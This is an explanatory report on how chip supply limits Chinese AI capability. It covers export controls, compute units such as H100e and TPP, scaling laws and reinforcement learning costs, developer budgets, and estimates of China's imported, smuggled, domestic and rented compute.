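# Chip supply and the future capability of Chinese AI systems

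## The question, and the parts of an AI chip that matter for it

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised processors, known as AI chips or accelerators. The computing power these chips supply, or "compute", is one of the main inputs to a model's quality. Leaders of most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Chinese developers have a harder problem than most because United States export rules have kept the most advanced chips from them since October 2022. They therefore use a mixture of Chinese chips, weaker foreign chips bought legally, smuggled chips, and chips rented in data centres abroad.

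The question is therefore how capable China's AI systems will be over the next few years, given the chips it can make and obtain. We can forecast what the systems will be able to do, or how far they will be behind the leading American models. Chinese models could improve every year and still fall further behind if American ones improved faster. And a model that is a year behind the best may still be good enough to worry a government or win a market.

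American officials need an answer every time they decide on an export licence. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, opened the way for case-by-case sales to China of the H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in the announcement that controlled sales would strengthen American technology (BIS, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* bases its case against such sales on a forecast that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The policy debate depends on how many chips China can make without the sales.

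On 16 November 2026, BIS addressed rented chips with a rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world. Judging how much such a rule hurts China requires knowing how much compute it has from other sources. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that without a credible figure, American views of the export controls are hunches.

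DeepSeek, one of China's best-known model developers, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report that cites unnamed sources and was relayed by TechNode (2026). It intends to use the chips for inference (running finished models to answer users) and has no current plan to train models on them. The schedule depends on how fast Huawei can produce the chips.

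### Inside an AI chip

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished device, which usually holds several dies. Counting dies instead of devices can double the total. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put sales of the company's Blackwell generation at six million, but he was counting dies. Epoch AI interprets the figure as three million devices.

The **logic die** does the arithmetic. Its speed depends on how many arithmetic units it holds, how fast they run and how steadily data reaches them. A newer process node (a generation of manufacturing) fits more transistors, and so more arithmetic units, into each square millimetre. Manufacturers cannot make a single logic die much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more arithmetic units place two or more dies side by side.

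**High-bandwidth memory** (HBM) is a vertical stack of thin memory dies that sits next to the logic die and has a very wide connection to it. It holds the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and feeds them to the arithmetic units. Its capacity, in gigabytes, limits how much of a model fits on one chip, and its bandwidth, in terabytes per second, limits how fast the chip can read from the memory. HBM is also the most expensive component, and it is scarce for China.

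**Packaging** joins the logic dies to the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Both sit on an interposer, a slab, usually made of silicon, with dense copper wiring, because an ordinary circuit board could not carry the thousands of tiny connections between them. Nvidia's Blackwell puts two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks into one package. A packaging failure can waste both working dies and working memory.

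The **links between chips** also affect training speed. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and a chip sits idle while it waits for data from the others. Nvidia connects 72 chips in one rack with very fast links. Huawei's chips are individually weaker, but it connects 384 of them across 16 racks and plans systems of 8,192.

No single company does all of this on either side.

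| Job | For Nvidia | For Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Huawei |
| Logic dies | TSMC, in Taiwan | SMIC, in China; earlier also TSMC |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea; Micron, in the US | CXMT and the smaller XMC, in China; also stockpiled and smuggled foreign stacks |
| Packaging | TSMC | Huawei's packaging partners |
| Fast links between chips | Nvidia | Huawei |

TSMC's advantage over SMIC starts with equipment. TSMC prints its densest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China cannot buy. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines, and its best mass-production process reaches about half the transistor density of the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's newest chips, according to figures in Epoch AI's study of Huawei's prospects.

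Chinese companies' AI chips can contain foreign parts. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found TSMC logic dies and Korean memory inside the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025. Past output of Ascends is therefore a poor guide to what China could make on its own. Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others also design AI chips, and they compete with Huawei for the same domestic memory.

### Two units for counting compute

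Counting chips is misleading because one chip may do many times the work of another. Epoch AI's median estimate is that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, about four times as many. Weighted by speed, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

The weighting most analysts use is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. It takes as its unit the H100, the Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022:

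H100e = the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed

"8-bit" refers to how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer digits makes numbers less precise but arithmetic faster; as a rule of thumb, halving the digits doubles the speed. The H100's 8-bit peak is 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second). This "dense" figure excludes the extra speed that makers advertise for calculations with many zeros.

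American export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slow, high-precision arithmetic on one scale. A fleet's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPP. The November rule applies to data centres that give Chinese-headquartered companies access to a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats from TechCrunch.

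Three chips will come up again and again.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (teraFLOPS) | H100e | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 296 | 0.15 | about 2,400 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 0.5 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1.0 | about 15,800 |

The H20 is a chip from the H100's generation that Nvidia cut down to fit the export rules of the time. ChinaTalk counts the about 1.5 million H20s sold to China as only 224,000 H100e, which gives the H20 its score of 0.15. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory (141 gigabytes instead of 80), so its score is exactly 1.

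These factors allow comparisons between fleets of very different chips. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 Ascends equal about 80,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates about the same capacity for an existing Huawei data centre, also in Inner Mongolia, that runs on older Ascend models. The three million H200s in the Council on Foreign Relations' warning would equal three million H100e. That is slightly more than the 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's central estimate of all the computing power Chinese developers could use, at home and abroad, at the time of its count.

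The easiest mistake to make when comparing chips is to mix bit lengths. Huawei advertises the Ascend 950 at 2 petaFLOPS (2,000 teraFLOPS), but that is its 4-bit speed. Comparing that figure with the H100's 8-bit speed makes the two chips look equally fast, but at 8 bits the Ascend 950 runs at 1,000 teraFLOPS, half the H100's speed. TPP prevents this mistake by multiplying speed by bit length, so the Ascend 950 scores 8,000 at both 4 bits (2,000 × 4) and 8 bits (1,000 × 8).

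Even correct conversions to H100e can give odd results. ChinaTalk's figures put the older Ascend 910C at about 0.77 H100e, well above its intended successor, the 950DT. Part of the drop is real. Huawei shrank each logic die from roughly 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC can make small dies with fewer rejects. The rest comes from how H100e is calculated. The 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits, where the H100 is slower than at 8 bits. The two scores therefore understate the newer chip's relative performance for developers who can work at 8 bits.

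### What the H100e leaves out

H100e measures peak arithmetic and nothing else. How much this matters depends on the job, and the H20 is the standard example.

When a model answers a question, the chip first processes the whole prompt at once. This stage, called prefill, takes a lot of arithmetic. The chip then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In this stage, called decode, it must read the model's weights from memory again for each token. Suppose the weights take up 80 gigabytes and the model uses all of them for every token. A chip with 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth can read them 50 times a second, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. At 1.6 terabytes per second, the maximum is 20. Serving many users together raises total output because the chip can read the weights once for all of them,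 but it must also read separate data for each conversation.

Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with those bandwidths and the same logic die. The 950DT has 4 terabytes per second, and the 950PR, which is meant for prefill, has 1.6. Both count as 0.5 H100e.

Nvidia designed the H20 after the American rules of October 2023 put much stricter limits on arithmetic performance. It cut the chip's arithmetic performance to about 15% of the H200's but gave it disproportionately high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference, though it counts as less than a sixth of an H100 when measured in H100e. A total in H100e therefore understates, perhaps by a lot, how much China's H20s add to its capacity to serve users, but is a fairer measure of what they add to training.

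Regulators have since taken memory into account. H200-class sales are limited to chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index of inference performance that also includes memory, as well as communication between chips. By that index, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year while plain compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

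H100e also ignores differences in software. Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably deliver a smaller share of their rated speed. No single correction factor would fix the unit, because it understates an H20 that serves users and probably overstates an Ascend in a training run. It is still the best common unit for a first count, because peak speeds are known for most chips, while measured performance on real work is not.

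### From chips to capability

The quality of Chinese models is usually measured by their capability lag, the time between a leading model reaching some level of performance and a Chinese model reaching the same level. If an American model first reaches a given score in January and a Chinese model first reaches it in August, the lag at that level is seven months. A single test can measure the lag only for a short time, because models soon reach the test's ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining many tests into one scale, allows comparisons over longer periods.

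A lag in months differs from a gap in points on a given day. The same seven-month lag means a wider gap in points when the leading models are improving quickly. The lag behind the best American models also can't be known until a Chinese model matches them. If no Chinese model has yet matched an American one released five months ago, we know only that the lag at that level exceeds five months.

Estimating how far Chinese AI systems will lag based on chip supply takes four estimates, each depending on the one before. The first is the stock of compute that Chinese developers can already use. Chip ownership is a poor guide to this stock because most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train on, as Epoch AI notes in *Data on AI Chip Owners*. ChinaTalk estimates the stock at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and the rented part is the least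 certain.

The AI chips available to China will be its existing stock plus those it makes and those it can still buy, smuggle or rent. The scarcest part limits how fast China can make its own. An AI chip needs both logic dies and memory, and the limit can shift from one to the other as factories expand.

The third estimate is of usable compute, which is lower than the total because some chips sit idle, some wait for data, and some serve customers when a developer would like to use them for training. DeepSeek's planned cluster, for example, would add about 80,000 H100e to China's total, but under current plans it would not contribute directly to DeepSeek's training runs.

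Model quality is the last link and the loosest, because better algorithms can make up for missing chips and a developer can also learn from a rival's models. It is still the one to examine first, because how much capability a doubling of compute adds determines how precise the other three estimates need to be.

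## How computing power turns into model capability

Developers use compute to run experiments, generate some of the training data, train the model on text, and then train it further on problems and tasks. The finished model also uses compute for every answer, and far more for one that takes long reasoning than for a quick one. Extra chips add a different amount of capability in each of these uses, so a forecaster needs some idea of how developers would divide them.

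### Pretraining and what it costs

Most of what a model knows comes from pretraining. The model reads trillions of tokens of text and predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (another name for its weights) so that the correct token becomes a little more likely. A model with more parameters can store more, and more text gives it more to store. Both cost compute, and a standard approximation gives the amount:

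training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

An operation is a single multiplication or addition. Running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter. During training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A finished model that just answers questions needs only about two operations per parameter for each token.

The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so putting the larger number into the formula overestimates the compute 18-fold. The formula also leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the company's next generation of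 models, states that attention becomes the main computational bottleneck when texts are extremely long.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains every number needed to test the formula. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, of which pretraining took 2.664 million. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower links between chips.

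- Operations: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3e24 (3.3 trillion trillion).
- Chip time: 2.664 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.6 billion seconds.
- Speed achieved: 3.3e24 ÷ 9.6 billion ≈ 343 trillion operations per second per chip.
- Utilisation of peak speed: 343 ÷ 989 (the H800's 16-bit peak, in trillions) ≈ 35%.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining on H800s, so DeepSeek's figure is at the top of a normal range. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, and measured against the 8-bit peak, its utilisation is only 17%. The disclosed hours are therefore believable, though this check can't prove them. ChinaTalk multiplies the hours by 1.5 because it thinks Chinese developers have reasons to understate their compute. The larger figure would imply a utilisation of 23% at 16 bits, which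 is just as plausible.

DeepSeek states in its report that the 2.788 million GPU hours exclude earlier research and test runs, though the figure is often misread as covering the model's whole development. It can hardly include all the computing behind V3's reasoning ability either. V3 learned to reason partly from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the total for post-training (everything after pretraining and the extension to longer texts) is 5,000 hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, one member of that series, at 100,000 hours. DeepSeek calculated its $5.6 million training cost by assuming a rent of $2 for each of the 2.788 million hours.

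Even so, DeepSeek-V3's training run used little computing power for its results. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the model with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse after 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which is also 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses.

### Scaling laws

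In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues measured how much language models improve with more compute. They tracked the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and found that it fell along a smooth curve over many orders of magnitude. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook account, gives the relation for compute as:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and increasing the compute tenfold lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

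A small fall in loss can still correspond to a large gain in what a model can do. OpenAI increased its pretraining compute about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). If the scaling exponent held throughout, the entire gain in capability between those two models came with one halving of the loss.

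Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues corrected that advice, finding that large models of the time, including GPT-3, had been trained on too little text for their size. Developers have since trained models on far more text relative to their size. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained on 400 tokens for each active parameter. This makes sense for a company that expects many users, because a smaller model with more training costs less to run for each answer.

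The basic curve has held up. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and reports that nearly all studies that fitted this simple form to their data found an exponent of about 0.05. It also notes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of OpenAI's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Experiments in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again showed approximate power laws for ordinary language models.

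A more careful version of the law adds a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly:

loss = floor + A × compute^(−α)

Here A and α are constants that researchers fit to their own training runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the fit is local and that the slope differs between settings. OpenAI could extrapolate to GPT-4 because it knew its own methods and data. A curve fitted to American models is a less reliable guide to the models of a Chinese developer that uses a different design.

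Better methods also produce more capability from the same computing power. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4.1-Flash matched the base version of V4-Pro, although it uses at most 16 billion active parameters and V4-Pro uses 49 billion. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes part of the gain to better selection of training data.

### A run of 5e26 operations

Now take a much larger training run, of 5e26 operations. That is about 150 times DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and about 50 times that of V4-Pro, for which the formula gives 9.7e24 (6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion tokens). The H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion operations per second, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. At 40% utilisation of that peak:

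- One H100 does 989 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4e19 operations a day.
- The run needs 5e26 ÷ 3.4e19 ≈ 14.6 million H100-days.
- 100,000 H100s would finish in 146 days.

The result is very sensitive to utilisation. At 20%, the same cluster would take 292 days, and the developer would probably choose a smaller run instead.

The run would use 100,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count. But it would take about 351 million chip-hours, more than the 298 million H100e-hours that ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese organisations spend on training in a year. Both can be true because most of the stock is serving users, waiting to be installed or spread across many owners. One developer would have to gather enough good training chips in one cluster and use them for nothing else for five months.

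Under the simple scaling law, 50 times V4-Pro's compute would lower the loss by about 18%. That is a real improvement, but whether it justifies using the chips depends on what else the developer could do with them.

### Reinforcement learning

One alternative is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes a lot of compute. One experiment in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) used 512 problems and 16 answers per problem at every training step. Over 200 steps, the model wrote 1.6 million answers of up to about 16,000 tokens each.

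Reinforcement learning (RL) is responsible for much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and programming. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. It attributes 18 months of gains to post-training and more RL compute, and adds that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining.

RL compute could grow so quickly because it started small. R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours of RL were only 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, according to Khatri and colleagues. Starting from R1-Zero's share, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute by about a third, but a second tenfold increase more than triples the total.

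The returns also look different from those of pretraining. Khatri and colleagues measured the share of test problems that a model solved and found that it followed an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^B)

The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model might start at 30%, with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 1,000 chip-hours and a B of 1. It would reach 45% after 1,000 chip-hours, 57% after 10,000 and 59.7% after 100,000, so the last 90,000 chip-hours would add less than three percentage points.

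Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, and it predicted the second half closely. They also found that more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the curve's ceiling from 52% to 61%, a gain that no amount of extra compute would have produced under the old method. Forecasts are less dependable elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues found that forecast accuracy varied with the training problems and the subject of the test. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size for a given RL budget also follows a power law. RL is becoming more predictable, but it is still much less predictable than pretraining.

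It is also unclear how far the gains from reinforcement learning (RL) spread to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model (from Alibaba) and a Gemma model (from Google) on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. A developer that wants broad ability probably has to pay for RL on many kinds of task.

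The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative offers an explanation based on information. Late in pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits. In RL, a pass-or-fail score gives it at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt may run to 10,000 tokens, or a million for long tasks. RL on the longest tasks therefore provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute. The Initiative acknowledges that this is only an upper limit and that some bits are more useful than others. For example, learning whether a program works is more useful than learning the exact wording of a website comment. The argument fits the patchy transfer that Cheng and colleagues saw a year later, but it doesn't show that RL must remain narrow.

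### Experiments and generated data

Large training runs are expensive, so developers test their ideas first. Sholto Douglas, an RL researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to be sure of its algorithms before committing to a big run. The article cites Grok 4 as a cautionary example. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some suspect that it lacked those rivals' algorithmic improvements.

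Small tests can't entirely replace large ones. Khatri and colleagues found that some RL methods that did better with little compute did worse with a lot. Their study used more than 400,000 chip-hours, on chips much faster than the H800, to settle on one good method. A developer that is short of chips has to test fewer ideas, test them at a smaller scale or wait longer for results.

Developers also use models to write training data. A larger model solves problems, a program discards the wrong solutions, and a smaller model learns from the rest. Cheng and colleagues made 40,000 mathematics examples this way. DeepSeek took the idea further with V4. It used RL to train a separate specialist model for each of several areas, including mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The compute used to train the specialists is part of the total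 needed for the final model, but the formula for pretraining doesn't include it.

### Longer reasoning and paying customers

A developer can also improve a model's answers without changing the model, by letting it write out more reasoning before it replies. In OpenAI's charts for o1, about 100 times as much reasoning raised the score on a mathematics competition from around 20% to around 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it from around 33% to around 66%. The philosopher Toby Ord infers that RL would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that this is too pessimistic about RL. The charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and RL methods have probably improved a lot since.

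Longer reasoning can partly make up for a smaller model, though it can't recover facts that the model never stored. When it reasons for longer, DeepSeek's V4-Flash does about as well on reasoning tests as V4-Pro, which has almost four times as many active parameters. V4-Flash still has less factual knowledge and does worse on the hardest multi-step tasks, according to *DeepSeek-V4*.

The drawback of reasoning is that it uses computing power for every answer, while training uses it only once. A company with few chips might therefore match a rival's best test score but be unable to offer that quality to millions of people. The cost of running a model at any fixed level of ability does fall quickly, by very roughly five- to tenfold a year according to Epoch AI, though it thinks benchmarks may overstate the ability of the cheaper models.

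Chips that serve customers contribute indirectly to the next model. Users' corrections and complaints show the developer where the model fails, and their payments fund more compute. So far, these payments have helped American companies much more than Chinese ones. In 2025, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its cost of serving customers by about $1.8 billion, or 44% of what it spent on compute for research and training. The corresponding shares for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai were around 10%, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI.

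### How developers divide their compute

MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts, so they are unusually easy to study. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports and are less certain.

| In millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
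| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Research and training as a share of both | 60% | 79% | 95% |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

Only a small part of the spending in the first row goes to the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu estimate that part at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest goes to experiments, generating data and unreleased models. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and the share falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

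If final training runs take a tenth of the research budget, a developer needs roughly ten times the cost of those runs to produce its models the way OpenAI did in 2024. A follower might need less because it can copy ideas that others have tested. MiniMax's figures fit that theory but Z.ai's don't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to tell whether it is right.

The balance is very different for China as a whole. ChinaTalk estimates that training needs about 128,000 H100e and inference 431,000, or 23% and 77%. Its inference total covers the whole economy, including video recommendations and surveillance. Its training total starts from DeepSeek-V3's disclosed hours, so an error in that figure would affect the whole training estimate. For forecasting how good the best Chinese models will be, the developers' own accounts deserve more weight than the national split, which is more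 useful for judging how widely China can use those models.

### When inference becomes research

All of this assumes that people do the research and chips run the experiments. If models can do research, a developer with spare inference capacity can get more research done by running copies of them that write code, set up experiments and analyse the results.

On rough assumptions, 10,000 H100e running all day could complete as much software and research-engineering work as 1,100 to 18,000 people do in an eight-hour day. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks of this kind that take a person an hour and a half. METR, which ran the tests, allowed it about 16 million tokens per task, including both what it read and what it wrote. The Oxford Martin article guesses that it wrote about 1 million of them. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, so an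 attempt would take between 1.25 and 20 hours of H100e time.

That is not the same as hiring that many researchers. The tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring, and someone still has to choose the right tasks and find the half that failed. The AI systems would also need to run experiments, which require additional chips, so a developer with plenty of ideas but no free cluster would gain little from having more ideas.

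In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* judged that the gains from using AI in AI research were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. It gives no measurements to support this, and the gains are probably larger now because models have improved since April. Epoch AI also points out that leading companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. This could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

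Automated research would also make inference chips more important for developing new models. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that some large Chinese companies planned to keep their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's Ascend chips for inference. Today, an Ascend chip that only serves customers helps the next model indirectly, through revenue and feedback. If it ran a research agent, it would contribute directly, but only if the Chinese model behind the agent were good enough to do the work.

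## Counting the computing power Chinese developers have

No public register lists the chips that Chinese companies use, and the four big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms. Analysts can estimate the total by adding up the chips that reached Chinese users by each route, or by working out how many chips the country's AI services must need. ChinaTalk tried both methods in April 2026 and got about 2.8 million H100e each time. The first method is more useful because others can check the figure for each route separately.

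### Adding up the chips

Aqib Zakaria's chip count for ChinaTalk has four parts.

| Channel | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

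For legal imports, Zakaria multiplied the number of each chip sold to China by its H100e score. The 116,000 H800s count as 116,000 H100e, and the 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000. Older A100s and A800s add about 100,000, and AMD's chips add another 22,000. This is the most reliable part of the count because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. It leaves out H200s, whose sale to China still faced unresolved regulatory questions.

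Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e of Chinese-designed chips, with 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the faster 910Cs. Nine other companies together sold almost as many chips, about 1.2 million, but those chips add only 204,000 H100e. Zakaria calls the Chinese-designed chips "homegrown", although many of the Ascends contain dies from TSMC. Huawei's claims about its deployments make Zakaria's 910C figure plausible. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade-press article from ServerNews, reports that Huawei says it has put more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 systems into operation. Each system has 384 chips, so together they contain at least 384,000.

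The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. That would be a 90% range only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, a rough calculation gives a narrower range of 2.2 to 4.0 million. The wider range is still safer because the method has other gaps. It ignores chips that have burned out, for example, and Zakaria is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten.

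ChinaTalk compares its figure of 2.8 million H100e for China with a world total of 20 million and concludes that China has more than an eighth of the world's compute (the exact share is 14%). The world total comes from Epoch AI's ownership data, which cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. It therefore omits most Chinese chip designers, but adding their 204,000 H100e would barely change China's share.

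### How many chips were smuggled

Both main estimates of smuggling build on one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to a median of 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Zakaria counted each of those chips as one H100e, though CNAS's own model assumed that about a third of them were slower A100s. He then simulated 2025 by drawing random values for each uncertain input 200,000 times, and got a median of 312,000 H100e. His earlier median was 240,000, but it rose by 30% after prosecutors accused people at Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

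Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses more evidence and gives a higher estimate, with a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the flow both as chips left legitimate supply chains and as they appeared on the Chinese market.

For the export end, it collected public allegations covering about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of that. One is Supermicro's. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI then allowed for chips that never reached China, for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody detected. Using the middle of each of its assumptions, the calculation goes roughly like this:

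- Supermicro: 141,000 H100e, of which between half and all reached China, so about 106,000.
- Megaspeed: 111,000 H100e, of which between none and all reached China, so about 56,000.
- All other cases: about 30,000.
- Together, less a fifth for false or exaggerated allegations: about 153,000.
- Divided by a detection rate of 25%: about 610,000.

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this end. The detection rate affects the estimate most by far. In the rough version, raising it from 10% to 80% lowers the estimate from 1.5 million to 190,000, which spans nearly all of Epoch AI's range (180,000 to 1.6 million). Epoch AI's figure of 25% is an informed guess about how often smugglers get caught, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

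Epoch AI made its estimate from the Chinese end by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. Both numbers are uncertain, so for 2024 it assumed ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. This gave about 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) over the two years. Blending the estimates from both ends gave 660,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's median is 46% higher than ChinaTalk's. About half of the difference comes from the number of chips (466,000 against 378,000) and half from their type. Epoch AI assumed that Blackwells, the generation after the H100, made up around half of the chips smuggled in 2025. ChinaTalk assumed fewer, which lowers its estimate because a B200, a common Blackwell model, counts as about 2.5 H100e. The evidence better supports Epoch AI's assumption. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after and most widely available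 chip on the Chinese black market in mid-2025, and the Supermicro indictment describes B200 shipments from April of that year.

Customs records can be used to check smuggling estimates without assuming a detection rate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. That is a lot for one route, and it makes the lowest smuggling estimates hard to believe. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's raises the April total from 2.8 million to about 3.1 million.

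### How many chips Chinese companies rent

Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's count. Zakaria listed the known clusters, gave each a range, and multiplied the result by a factor to account for unreported clusters. The biggest unknown was a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Publicly documented deals cover only a small part of the total. In December 2025, for example, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s in Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 37,500 H100e, and 27 such deals would be needed to reach ChinaTalk's median.

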